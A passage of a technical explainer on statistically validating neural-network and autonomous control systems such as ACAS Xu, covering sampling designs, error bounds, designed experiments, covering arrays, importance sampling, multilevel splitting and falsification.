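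Most failures of interest lie between these two cases. For example, the slow-fast encounters from the previous section make up one in 100 uniform draws. In a Latin hypercube with ten runs, exactly one run has an ownship from the slowest tenth of its range and exactly one has an intruder from the fastest tenth. The chance that these are the same run is 10%, while ten independent samples have a 9.6% chance of including a slow-fast encounter. With 100 runs, the chances are 67% for the Latin hypercube and 63% for independent sampling. The n·p limit leaves the most room for improvement when n·p equals 1, and even then the best possible arrangement only raises the chance from 63% to 100%.

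The 3/n bound for runs without a failure also assumes independent runs, and it can be wrong for a Latin hypercube. In the two-run example above, where the system fails half the time, a Latin hypercube has a 50% chance of producing no failures, compared with 25% for independent runs. An assessor who intends to report that bound should draw the runs independently.

### An error bound that fails for yes-or-no responses

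Quasi-Monte Carlo has an error bound that holds with certainty instead of 95% confidence. It is called the Koksma-Hlawka inequality:

|average over the n points − true average| ≤ V · D

D, the star discrepancy, measures how uneven the points are. It is the largest difference, over all boxes with one corner at the origin, between the fraction of the points inside the box and the box's volume. V, the Hardy-Krause variation, measures how much the response goes up and down.

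In one variable, V is the total rise and fall. A response that jumps from "pass" to "fail" and back once has V = 2. For n points at the centres of n equal slices, D is 1/(2n), so the error for this response is at most 1/n. If 2,000 evenly spaced tests all pass and any failures form a single interval, the failure probability is certain to be at most one in 2,000. Each extra interval adds 2 to V, and the tests do not show how many intervals there are.

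With two or more variables, V is usually infinite. Its two-variable part is the limit of a sum over the cells of a grid on the square as the grid gets finer. Each cell contributes the absolute difference between the summed responses at its bottom-left and top-right corners and the summed responses at its other two corners. Along a vertical or horizontal edge of the failure region, each cell has two failing corners on the same side, so the two sums are equal and the cell contributes 0. Along a sloping edge, some cells have a single failing corner and contribute 1. On a grid with m cells per side, a diagonal edge produces at least m such cells, so the total grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

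*Low-discrepancy point sets for non-uniform measures* (2013) gives a flat-sided region whose faces are not all parallel to the axes as an example of infinite variation. A ReLU network produces such regions because the boundary between safe and dangerous outputs is a tilted flat surface on each of its linear pieces. Starting from a box with edges parallel to the axes does not help much, since the slightest deformation of a response can make a small variation infinite (Aistleitner and Dick, 2014, *Functions of bounded variation, signed measures, and a general Koksma-Hlawka inequality*).

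Brandolini, Colzani and colleagues (2011), in *On Koksma-Hlawka inequality*, proved a version of the inequality that allows jumps at the edge of a region of any shape. It measures how unevenly the points cover that region. For a yes-or-no response, this measure includes the gap between the fraction of points that fail and the true failure probability. That gap is the error the assessor wanted to bound, so the inequality is not useful until the assessor knows the failure region.

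Even a finite V is very hard to compute, and *An evaluation of estimation techniques for probabilistic reachability* (2018) concludes that the original inequality gives no practical way to evaluate the error. The usual upper bound on D is also weak when there are many variables, because it is proportional to (ln n)^d / n for n points in d variables. For a million points, this expression is about 0.5 in five variables and 48 million in twelve, while 1/√n, which governs the error of independent sampling, is 0.001. Constants would change these figures, and actual errors are usually much smaller, but an assessor cannot report those smaller errors as a guarantee.

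### When a grid of points is a proof

A full grid can guarantee finding any failure region of a given size. With ten values per variable, at the centres of the ten tenths, every cube with sides of 0.1 contains a grid point. In five variables this takes 100,000 runs. To rule out failure entirely, the assessor must also know that no failure region is smaller than the cube, which can be established from a limit on how fast the response can change.

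Suppose the response measures safety, with values of zero or below counting as failures. Suppose also that the assessor has proved a slope bound L, meaning that moving every variable by at most r changes the response by at most L·r. If the response is above some margin m at every grid point, then it stays above zero everywhere within a distance m/L of each grid point. If every point in the space is that close to some grid point, this finite set of evaluations proves that the system has no failures anywhere in the space.

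With a slope of 10 and a margin of 0.1, each grid point covers a distance of 0.01 in every direction, or a cube with sides of 0.02, so the grid needs 50 points per variable. For five variables, that is 50⁵, or about 310 million points. Evaluating them would take about an hour at 0.012 milliseconds each, the time the small ACAS Xu networks need. For twelve variables, the grid needs 50¹², or about 2.4 × 10²⁰ points, which would take the same computer about 93 million years.

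The covering number is the smallest number of such cubes that covers the space. No arrangement can use fewer cubes than the grid here, because each cube has a volume of 0.02⁵ and the space has a volume of 1. A Latin hypercube or Sobol sample of the same size would leave some places uncovered. The covering and the slope bound L must also use the same measure of distance. If L refers to straight-line distance, the corners of each cube are too far from its centre, and a grid in five variables needs 112 points per variable, or about 18 billion points.

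The spiked network from the first section illustrates the argument. Its steepest slope is 100, and an output above 0.5 is dangerous. If the output were zero at every grid point, the margin would be 0.5 and each point would cover a distance of 0.005 on either side, so 1,000 points at 0.005, 0.015 and so on would cover the range from 0 to 10. But the network outputs 0.5 at 3.465 and 3.475, so the margin there is zero and the proof fails, as it should.

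A sound slope bound has to come from the network's weights. The simplest method for the spiked network adds the absolute slopes of its three terms, which gives 100 + 200 + 100 = 400. This bound is valid but four times too high, so it requires four times as many points in one variable and would require 4⁵, or 1,024, times as many in five. For networks with several layers, a similar method multiplies the largest amplification of each layer, and the product is usually far above the true slope.

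The steepest change between any two tested points can never exceed the network's true maximum slope, so using it as an estimate of that slope can only err on the unsafe side. The engineer who tested the spiked network at every tenth saw zero 101 times and would estimate a slope of zero, and a single test would then appear to prove the whole range safe. Estimating the slope this way assumes that there is no spike between the tested points, which is what the proof is supposed to establish. The same objection applies to verifiers that infer a network's output range from Latin hypercube points and a local search, such as *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025). A later section covers their guarantees.

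The grid proof also needs a response without jumps. The five scores of an ACAS Xu network change continuously with its inputs, so they have a slope bound. The advisory, however, switches abruptly when one score drops below another, so two encounters that start almost identically can receive opposite turns and end with very different separations. The separation in the closed loop may therefore have no finite slope bound, however fine the grid.

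## Designed experiments: factorial, response-surface and combinatorial tests

Latin hypercube and Sobol points suit simulations that return the same result every time they are run with the same settings. Design of experiments began with physical tests, in which results vary from run to run and each run may use up a missile or a day on a test range. It aims to find out, from perhaps a few dozen runs, which factors (variables the tester can set) affect the result, how large their effects are, and whether the effect of one depends on the setting of another.

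In the US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), the standard precautions against noise are replication, randomisation and blocking. Testers repeat runs to measure how much the results vary. They run the settings in random order so that a gradual change, such as rising temperature, doesn't look like the effect of a factor. They group similar runs into blocks, such as all the runs on one day, and subtract the differences between blocks.

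### Three factors in eight runs

A full factorial design runs every combination of the chosen levels. Take an encounter in which a remote pilot follows the advisories of a collision avoidance system. The tester varies the speed of the ownship, the speed of the intruder (200 or 1,000 ft per second for each) and the pilot's delay (none or 5 seconds), and records how close the aircraft come. The results are made up:

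| Run | Ownship | Intruder | Delay | Closest approach (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow | slow | none | 4,800 |
| 2 | fast | slow | none | 5,000 |
| 3 | slow | fast | none | 2,800 |
| 4 | fast | fast | none | 4,600 |
| 5 | slow | slow | 5 s | 4,400 |
| 6 | fast | slow | 5 s | 4,600 |
| 7 | slow | fast | 5 s | 2,000 |
| 8 | fast | fast | 5 s | 3,800 |

The main effect of a factor is the average result at its high level minus the average at its low level. For the delay, this is 3,700 − 4,300 = −600 ft.

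An interaction measures how much the effect of one factor depends on another. With a slow intruder, a fast ownship adds 200 ft on average (4,800 against 4,600). With a fast intruder, it adds 1,800 ft (4,200 against 2,400). The interaction is half the difference between these two effects, or 800 ft.

Each of these estimates uses all eight runs. A tester who instead changed one factor at a time from run 1 would need 16 runs for equally precise main effects, four at the starting point and four for each change, and would also miss the interaction. From run 1, a faster ownship adds 200 ft and a faster intruder removes 2,000 ft, so the tester would expect 3,000 ft when both are fast, but run 4 gives 4,600 ft.

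### How many runs

In a two-level design with N runs, the standard error of an effect is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of repeated runs. If σ were 500 ft in the example above, the standard error would be about 350 ft, and the estimated −600 ft effect of the delay could be mostly noise.

The simulation guidebook gives the example of a missile whose miss distance has a standard deviation of 10 metres. A new version counts as an improvement only if its average miss distance is at least 5 metres shorter. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-metre difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 125 runs. Detecting a 20-metre difference would take about 8.

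The same guidebook describes a laser system that protects helicopters from heat-seeking missiles. It reports that if effects are twice as large as σ, about 34 runs give an 80% chance of detecting each main effect and two-factor interaction, compared with 162 runs to test every combination. However, the guidebook lists two levels for four of the factors and three for the fifth, which makes only 48 combinations, so the saving is smaller than it appears.

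### Half the runs

Suppose the tester can run only four of the eight encounters. A standard choice is to use a delay when the two speeds match and no delay when they differ, which leaves runs 2, 3, 5 and 8. Each factor is still at each level in two runs. The delay's effect is now (4,400 + 3,800)/2 − (5,000 + 2,800)/2 = +200 ft, so a slower pilot appears to make the encounter safer.

This happens because comparing delay with no delay is now the same as comparing matching speeds with differing speeds. The estimate is the sum of the delay's effect and the interaction between the two speeds, −600 + 800 = +200, and no analysis of these four runs can separate them. This is called aliasing, or confounding. Each speed's effect is likewise aliased with the interaction between the other speed and the delay. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and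 Technology (NIST), describes this as the drawback of building the third factor's column from the product of the first two.

Running the other half of the design separates the delay's effect from the interaction. Runs 1, 4, 6 and 7 give −1,400 ft, which is the delay's effect minus the interaction. The delay's own effect is the average of +200 and −1,400, or −600 ft, and the interaction is half their difference, or 800 ft.

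Aliasing can be less harmful with more factors. A well-chosen half of a four-factor design has eight runs and aliases each main effect only with the interaction among the other three factors, which is often small. Two-factor interactions are still aliased with each other in pairs, and NIST again recommends doing the other eight runs if a tester needs to separate them.

### Curved responses

Two levels per factor cannot reveal curvature. The simplest check is to add a centre run, with both speeds and the delay halfway between their levels. The eight corner runs average 4,000 ft. If the centre run gave 2,500 ft, with little noise, the response would have to curve between the levels.

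Response-surface designs fit a quadratic model, which for factors x₁ to x_k is

y = b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢᵢxᵢ² + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The last sum runs over all pairs of factors. The model has 10 coefficients for three factors and 91 for twelve, so the number of runs grows far more slowly than in a grid. The most common choice, the central composite design, combines the corner runs with centre runs and two further runs along each factor's axis. A Box-Behnken design uses three levels and leaves out the corners, which can save runs but makes its predictions poor there. This is a serious drawback if the dangerous case puts every factor at an extreme, as run 7 above did with a slow ownship, a fast intruder and a delay.

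The method assumes that the true response is close to one quadratic surface over the whole region. Testers often shrink the region to meet this condition, but a safety assessment usually has to cover all of the original region.

### Emulators that choose the next run

A Gaussian process emulator is more flexible. It treats the unknown response as a random function and assumes that nearby settings give similar results. The tester specifies how similar through a kernel, which gives the covariance between the results at two settings a distance r apart. The simulation guidebook gives the most common one:

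K(r) = τ² · e^(−r²/λ)

Here τ sets how much the response varies overall, and λ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. After a single noiseless run, the standard deviation of the prediction at distance r is τ·√(1 − e^(−2r²/λ)). If the inputs range from 0 to 1, τ is 1,000 ft and λ is 0.02, the standard deviation is about 200 ft at a distance of 0.02 from the run and about 800 ft at 0.1. At 0.3, the run provides almost no information.

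An adaptive design uses these predictions to choose the next run. The tester typically starts with a Latin hypercube sample, fits the emulator, and then picks the setting where the predicted pass or fail is least certain. One rule divides the gap between the prediction and the safety limit by the standard deviation and picks the setting with the smallest result. With a limit of 500 ft, an encounter with a predicted separation of 1,500 ft and a standard deviation of 400 ft scores 2.5, and one with a predicted separation of 700 ft and a standard deviation of 50 ft scores 4. The tester runs the first encounter, although its predicted separation is larger, then refits the emulator and repeats.

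This kernel assumes that the response has derivatives of every order and that λ is the same everywhere. Other kernels allow rougher responses, but the usual ones still assume continuity. An emulator can do badly when the response is less smooth than its kernel assumes. The spiked network's output is zero at all 101 tested points, so the best-fitting τ is zero, and the emulator predicts zero everywhere with no uncertainty.

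### Abrupt switches

The ACAS Xu advisory is discontinuous because it switches wherever two of the network's scores cross. In the closed-loop model that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analysed, the system selects an advisory every two seconds, and one switch can change every later advisory.

Suppose an intruder approaches nearly head-on. The system turns the ownship left if the intruder is slightly to the right, and right if it is slightly to the left. Either way, the ownship ends up 3,000 ft to one side of its original path. A tester runs the encounter with the intruder 10 degrees to each side and draws a straight line between the two results. With the intruder one degree to the right, the line predicts a displacement of 300 ft, but the true displacement is 3,000 ft.

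A quadratic surface can't reproduce a jump in the response, because polynomials are continuous. An emulator with a large length scale λ turns the jump into a slope and tends to overshoot on either side. With a small λ it can follow the jump more closely, but each run provides information only about its immediate surroundings, so the tester needs about as many runs as for a grid.

In this example, the line makes a safe encounter look dangerous, but the opposite error matters more. If the network ordered a turn towards the intruder only at bearings between 4 and 5 degrees, both runs would look fine, and the line would still predict a displacement away from the intruder of 1,200 to 1,500 ft at those bearings.

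The tester could instead fit the five continuous scores. However, their slopes change abruptly wherever one of the network's 300 units switches on or off, so a single quadratic surface fits them poorly over a wide region. Even an accurate fit would describe only one decision, not the whole encounter.

### Covering arrays

Combinatorial testing looks for failures rather than measuring effects. It assumes that a combination of a few settings triggers each failure, regardless of the other factors' settings. A covering array of strength t is a list of tests in which every combination of settings of any t factors appears at least once.

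Ten factors with two levels each have 1,024 combinations, but six tests cover all pairs:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
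| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column has a 1 in three of the last five tests, and no two columns have the same three. Any two such sets of three overlap, so every pair of factors takes the values (1, 1) in at least one test. Because the sets differ, each pair also takes the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it takes (0, 0) in test 1.

When a test fails, the tester doesn't yet know which of its 45 pairs of settings is responsible. The array also misses some combinations of three or more factors. Any three factors have eight combinations of settings, and six tests can include at most six of them.

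### How many factors real failures involve

The right strength depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares 329 error reports from a large NASA data system with earlier studies. One earlier study covered 15 years of US recalls of medical devices with software faults, and 109 of its 342 cases contained enough detail to count the conditions. Testing all pairs would have detected 97% of these flaws, and the other three needed three or four conditions. In another study, of an early web browser and server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.

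If no failure depends on more than six factors interacting, then testing all six-way combinations is as good as testing everything, at least for factors with a few distinct values. Covering lower-order combinations also takes far fewer tests than exhaustive testing. With 20 factors of ten values each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 tests could cover all four-way combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", but cautions that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

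Bug reports may understate how many conditions a failure needs, since failures that need many at once are less likely to occur and be reported. Pairwise tests also did less well on the program closest to an autonomous controller, the Remote Agent, which planned operations aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. They exposed over 80% of two classes of planning flaws, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* includes a module of TCAS, the collision avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace, but researchers planted the errors in that module.

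None of these counts comes from a trained neural network, and there is reason to expect networks to differ. A programmer writes conditions such as "altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2", and one or two of them are often enough to trigger a fault. In a network, each unit combines the whole previous layer, so a failure region can easily depend on every input. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. If the tester cuts each into ten slices, covering all five-way combinations means testing all 100,000 cells, which is the same as testing the grid exhaustively. A pairwise array of 180 tests would reach at most 180 of those cells.

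Slicing also requires the tester to assume that all values in a slice behave alike. Kuhn and colleagues consider this reasonable for many programs if the tester chooses the slices well. But in a network, the dangerous inputs may fill only part of a slice, as the spike does. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for real-time software and software that depends on sequences of events, and a closed loop fits that description.

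### What defence testers recommend

US defence regulations require statistical test methods. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends designed experiments as an efficient way to explore operating conditions that could easily number in the billions or trillions. It also recommends sequential testing, and emulators of complex simulations that testers check against real-world data.

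The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more cautious advice for systems with machine learning. It states that average and worst-case performance typically need separate tests. Designed experiments might measure the average. To find the worst case, testers need to search for failures between the design points, choosing each test based on the results of the last. Formal methods can sometimes bound a network's worst error.

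According to the guidebook, designed experiments "tend to overestimate the predictability" of a learned system's behaviour because they assume that the response is continuous between test points and that the variation at those points limits the interpolation error. Conventional systems have sudden changes too, but engineers know where to expect them, as with aircraft performance near Mach 1. For most learned systems, no theory predicts where sudden changes will occur. IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses, likewise judges the state space of autonomous systems too complex and nonlinear for designed experiments to guarantee adequate coverage.

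The guidebook extends its warning to covering arrays, although they don't fit a curve. Their weakness is assuming that one value can represent a whole slice.

Combinatorial ideas can also help judge test data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) suggests checking whether the combinations of features that occur in operation also occur in the test dataset. A dataset with images taken at night and images taken in snow, but none taken on a snowy night, would have a gap. The manual applies to supervised learning, which includes networks trained to imitate a table, such as the ACAS Xu networks. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

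### Settings that nobody ran

A tester can use the eight encounters to predict that two aircraft at 600 ft per second, with no pilot delay, will come within about 4,300 ft of each other. A statistical package will add an interval that accounts for noise in the runs, but the interval is valid only if the form of the model is correct. All eight runs are at the corners of the design, so if the system gives a bad advisory at middling speeds, neither the prediction nor the interval will reflect it.

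The simulation guidebook recommends judging an emulator's predictions on data that played no part in building it. If the tester fixes the emulator first and then makes new runs at 300 settings drawn at random from the operating distribution, the 3/n bound applies, with a "failure" meaning a prediction off by more than, say, 500 ft. If none of the 300 predictions fails, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the emulator errs by more than 500 ft in at most 1% of situations. This claim needs no assumption about smoothness, but it puts no limit on how wrong the emulator may be in the remaining 1%, which may include the collisions.

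A covering array supports a claim without a fitted model. If the system is deterministic and all six tests pass, then no single factor setting or pair of settings is enough to cause a failure. This conclusion extends to the 1,018 untested combinations, but it rules out only failures caused by one setting or a pair of settings, and only at the two levels tested.

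## Searching for rare failures

To measure a failure probability of one in a million to within 10%, an engineer needs about 100 million plain Monte Carlo runs, of which only about 100 will fail. Steering the runs towards failures makes better use of computing time, but the share of runs that fail then no longer estimates the failure rate directly. Some methods correct for the steering and can still estimate the rate, while others only produce examples of failures.

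*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any disturbance that makes a system violate its safety property (falsification), finding the most likely such disturbance, and estimating the probability of failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also treats falsification and failure-probability estimation as separate techniques. Designers can use an example of a failure to see what to fix, but they need a probability estimate to check whether the system meets a numerical limit on failures.

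### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the engineer draws situations from a substitute distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are common. Each failure then gets a weight that corrects for the substitution. If d(x) is the density of the operating distribution at situation x and q(x) is the density of the proposal, the estimated failure probability is

(1/n) · Σ d(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail

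If the proposal distribution makes a situation 100 times as common as it is in operation, a failure in that situation counts as one-hundredth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that can occur in operation.

If all inputs from 0 to 10 are equally likely in the spiked network example, d is 0.1 everywhere and the failure probability is 0.001. An engineer who suspects trouble near 3.47 draws inputs evenly between 3.4 and 3.5, where q is 10. One run in ten fails, each failure has a weight of 0.1/10 = 0.01, and the estimate averages 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A relative error of 10% takes about 900 runs this way, compared with about 100,000 with plain Monte Carlo sampling.

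The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in their natural proportions. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. Garnier (2020), in *Rare event simulation*, says this proposal cannot be used because its formula already contains the failure probability.

Practical methods approach the ideal proposal distribution over several rounds. In the cross-entropy method, the engineer draws a batch of runs, picks out those that came closest to failing, fits a new proposal distribution to them, and repeats.

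Long simulations make importance sampling harder because the weight of a run is a product over all its time steps. Suppose the proposal raises the chance of a left turn from 50% to 60% at every step, and the turns have nothing to do with failure. The number of runs needed for a given precision then grows by about 4% per step, which makes it about eight times as high over 50 steps and about 700 million times as high over 500. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) let the proposal depend on the current state, so that it can change the odds only where that matters.

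### A confident underestimate

Suppose the network has a second, identical spike at 7.47 that the engineer doesn't know about, so the true failure probability is 0.002. Runs between 3.4 and 3.5 never reach the second spike, so the estimate is still 0.001, with a reported error of 10%. More runs there would reduce the reported error, but the estimate would stay near 0.001.

A common precaution is to draw half the runs from the whole range and half from 3.4 to 3.5. The estimate is then correct on average, but a single assessment can still be badly wrong. With 900 runs, there is a 64% chance that none lands on the dangerous part of the second spike, in which case the engineer would report about 0.001, give or take 14%. If one run does land there, its weight of 2 raises the estimate by 2/900, to about 0.0032.

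Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, note that importance sampling can miss the less likely kinds of failure when failures lie in several separate regions, a well-known problem in simulated robotics. They train a normalizing flow, a reversible network that maps simulated outcomes onto a simple bell-shaped distribution. They then look for a proposal distribution to sample from in that simpler space, where the separate regions are easier to explore. They report better coverage of failures on a robot, a drifting racing car and an F-16 recovering from a dive. They checked the estimates against as many as 10 million plain runs, so these tests involved failures that plain simulation could also measure, and they provide little evidence about one-in-a-billion failures.

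### Driving among dangerous virtual cars

In a 2023 *Nature* study, a University of Michigan team applied the idea to automated vehicles. They drove a real car on test tracks among virtual ones, whose drivers they had trained only on the dangerous moments in traffic data. According to Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the university's own announcement, this cut the test miles required by 99.99% and sped up testing by thousands of times. If a factor of 10,000 also applied to measuring death rates, Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles would shrink to 880,000, which their hundred cars could drive in about 15 days.

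To build this kind of environment, researchers find out which manoeuvres endanger the car under test by using a surrogate, a simple model of how such a car drives. At each critical moment, the environment makes other drivers' manoeuvres more common in proportion to the surrogate's chance of crashing after them. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard one time in 1,000, and the surrogate crashes in a tenth of those cases and in no others. The virtual car ahead then brakes hard every time, and each crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash.

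If the real car copes well with hard braking but crashes when a neighbour drifts slowly into its lane, this environment will rarely include that drift. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), including Shuo Feng, who worked on the *Nature* study, warn that this can make the estimated crash rate too low. They combine several surrogates to cover more kinds of unsafe driving, and adjust the mix as results from the real car come in. In simulated overtaking, this took fewer tests than the earlier environment. It still misses any weakness that none of the surrogates shares.

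### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no proposal. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing, such as the closest approach of two aircraft. For an encounter in which the aircraft fly at the same height, so that coming within 500 ft is a failure, the procedure might go as follows, with made-up distances:

1. Draw N encounters from the operating distribution, simulate them, and find the distance that one-tenth of them came within, say 4,000 ft.
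2. Discard the other nine-tenths and copy the survivors at random until there are N encounters again.
3. Change each copy slightly at random, many times over. Reject any change that takes the closest approach back above 4,000 ft, and accept the others at a rate that preserves the proportions of the operating distribution.
4. Find the distance that one-tenth of the new set came within, say 2,500 ft, and go back to step 2 with that distance as the limit.

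If the limit reaches 500 ft after six levels, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Each level only requires estimating a probability of one in ten, which is easy.

For a single level, the squared relative error is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1·N) = 9/N. If the six levels are independent, their squared relative errors add up to 54/N. A relative error of 10% means 54/N = 0.01, so N = 5,400, or about 32,000 runs in total instead of 100 million. A probability of one in a billion takes nine levels and about 73,000 runs instead of 100 billion. This ideal case leaves out the computation for the random changes in step 3 and assumes that the changed copies are as good as independent draws.

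The method is adaptive when it chooses each limit from the runs, as in this example. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) notes that engineers also call this adaptive method subset simulation.

### Splitting compared with formal verifiers

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied adaptive splitting to a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers could settle all 500 of its test properties, of which 328 held and 172 had counterexamples. Webb and his colleagues drew inputs uniformly from the region each property covers, with 10,000 inputs per level and 1,000 random changes to each copy. For comparison, they ran 10 billion plain samples on each property.

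Splitting and plain sampling both estimated a violation rate of zero for all 328 properties that held. Plain sampling also estimated zero for eight of the 172 violated properties, because their counterexamples were too rare. Splitting found counterexamples for all 172, and its estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever plain sampling could measure the rate. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with plain sampling.

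Splitting needed far more evaluations than in the ideal case because of the random changes. Ten thousand copies with 1,000 changes each require 10 million evaluations per level, or about 60 million for a probability of one in a million. Plain sampling would need about 185 million to reach the same ideal precision, only three times as many. At one in ten billion, however, splitting takes about 100 million evaluations and plain sampling about 1.1 trillion. Webb and his colleagues also found that using 100 changes instead of 1,000 made little difference in this test, so splitting could need only about a tenth as many evaluations.

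When a property holds, no run reaches the failure level, so the procedure would never end. Webb and his colleagues therefore stopped it and returned zero once the running estimate fell below a threshold, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in one experiment. A counterexample found by the procedure proves that the property fails, but a result of zero does not prove that it holds.

They used this difference to check a method that trains image classifiers to be provably robust. For each of 50 test images, they used the training method to try to prove that no small change to the image would alter the classification, and used splitting to search for such a change. The share of images with a proof is a lower limit on the actual share of robust images, and the share for which splitting found no such change is an upper limit. For larger changes to the images, the proof method ran out of memory, and only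 splitting gave a result. Splitting also worked on a network with about 2 million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate.

### Falsification

A falsifier doesn't have to estimate the probability of failure, so it can search directly for a counterexample. In a gradient attack, a program starts from some input, uses the network's weights to calculate how a small change in each variable would affect the output, and moves the input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. It repeats this until it finds a violation. If it stops making progress first, it tries another starting point.

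When the response is smooth, an attack can find a tiny failure region from far away. The spiked network is flat almost everywhere, so an attack makes progress only if it starts between 3.46 and 3.48, where the output has a slope. At least one of 100 random starting points lands in this range 18% of the time. Testing 100 random inputs without an attack finds a failure about 10% of the time, so the gradient helps very little.

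In a closed loop, the falsifier has to search over whole sequences of events. With five possible advisories at each of 40 steps, there are about 9 × 10²⁷ advisory sequences. Most tools give each simulated trajectory a robustness score, which measures how far it stayed from violating the safety property, and use a general optimisation method to lower the score. Others grow a tree of trajectories outward from the starting state. Bak and Tran's backward search (described in the section on closed-loop ACAS Xu analysis) starts from collisions instead.

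Falsifiers can also use set-based methods to narrow the search. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) groups the possible sequences of control decisions into sets and computes a guaranteed range of robustness scores for each set. It discards the sets whose range shows they are safe and searches the rest, starting with those that seem most likely to contain a failure. On models of a water tank and a car engine, this cut the search time by up to 98.27%. The discarded sets are guaranteed to be safe only if the neural network that models the physics stays within an assumed error of the real system.

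### Adaptive stress testing

Failures are easy to find if the search can use any disturbance at all. An oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no automated car can avoid that collision. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore searched for the most likely path to a failure. Their program uses reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error to maximise a reward. The reward includes a bonus for reaching a failure, a penalty equal to the miss distance if the run ends safely, and a penalty at each step that grows as the disturbance becomes less likely. The program controls the simulator only through the simulator's random seeds, so it needs no access to the system's internal workings.

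Researchers tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large crewed aircraft, which tells pilots to climb or descend. The prototypes were conventional software, not neural networks. For each encounter, a program varied what the pilots did when they weren't following an advisory and searched for a near mid-air collision. It found one in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three.

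The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search found some sequence of pilot actions that leads to a collision. It is not a failure rate, because many of those sequences were extremely unlikely. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters from the same statistical model of US air traffic, a later prototype had about 1.7 near mid-air collisions per 10,000.

The examples were still useful. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so an order to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the higher one. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

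Lee and his colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system fails and the other doesn't. Starting from 2,700 encounters each way, they found 28 paths on which ACAS X had a near mid-air collision and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and 39 paths with the opposite result. The program kept up to ten paths per encounter, so many of these are variations on the same case. The paths came from 10 and 22 starting encounters, respectively. ACAS X also did better in the large simulations, with 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions, but only the simulations measure the size of the difference.

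### When a search finds nothing

In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, there may have been no path to a collision, or the program may have missed it. Lee and his colleagues say the search cannot distinguish these cases. Splitting has the same limitation, although it returns an estimate of the failure probability.

Suppose the small network has a broad hill between 6 and 10 as well as the spike at 3.47, and that the output on the hill climbs to 0.4, below the limit of 0.5. An engineer applies splitting with 100 runs per level. There is an 82% chance that none of the first 100 runs lands on the spike, in which case the highest-scoring tenth all lie on the hill. Their copies stay on the hill if the random changes are small. At each level, the estimate falls by a factor of ten while the score rises towards 0.4. Eventually the estimate drops below the stopping threshold and the method returns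 zero, although the network fails one time in a thousand. The same thing can happen with 10,000 runs per level if the spike is 100 times narrower.

Miss distance can mislead a search in the same way. In the failure that Bak and Tran found, the system orders the ownship to turn back into the intruder's path. In neighbouring encounters without that order, the aircraft may end up far apart, so the score would not guide a search towards the failure. Some systems give only a pass or a fail, with no score. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such systems that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next tests. Like the emulators in the previous section, that model must make assumptions about where failures lie between tested points.

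An assessor can sometimes get a bound from an unsuccessful search by counting only the runs whose odds are known:

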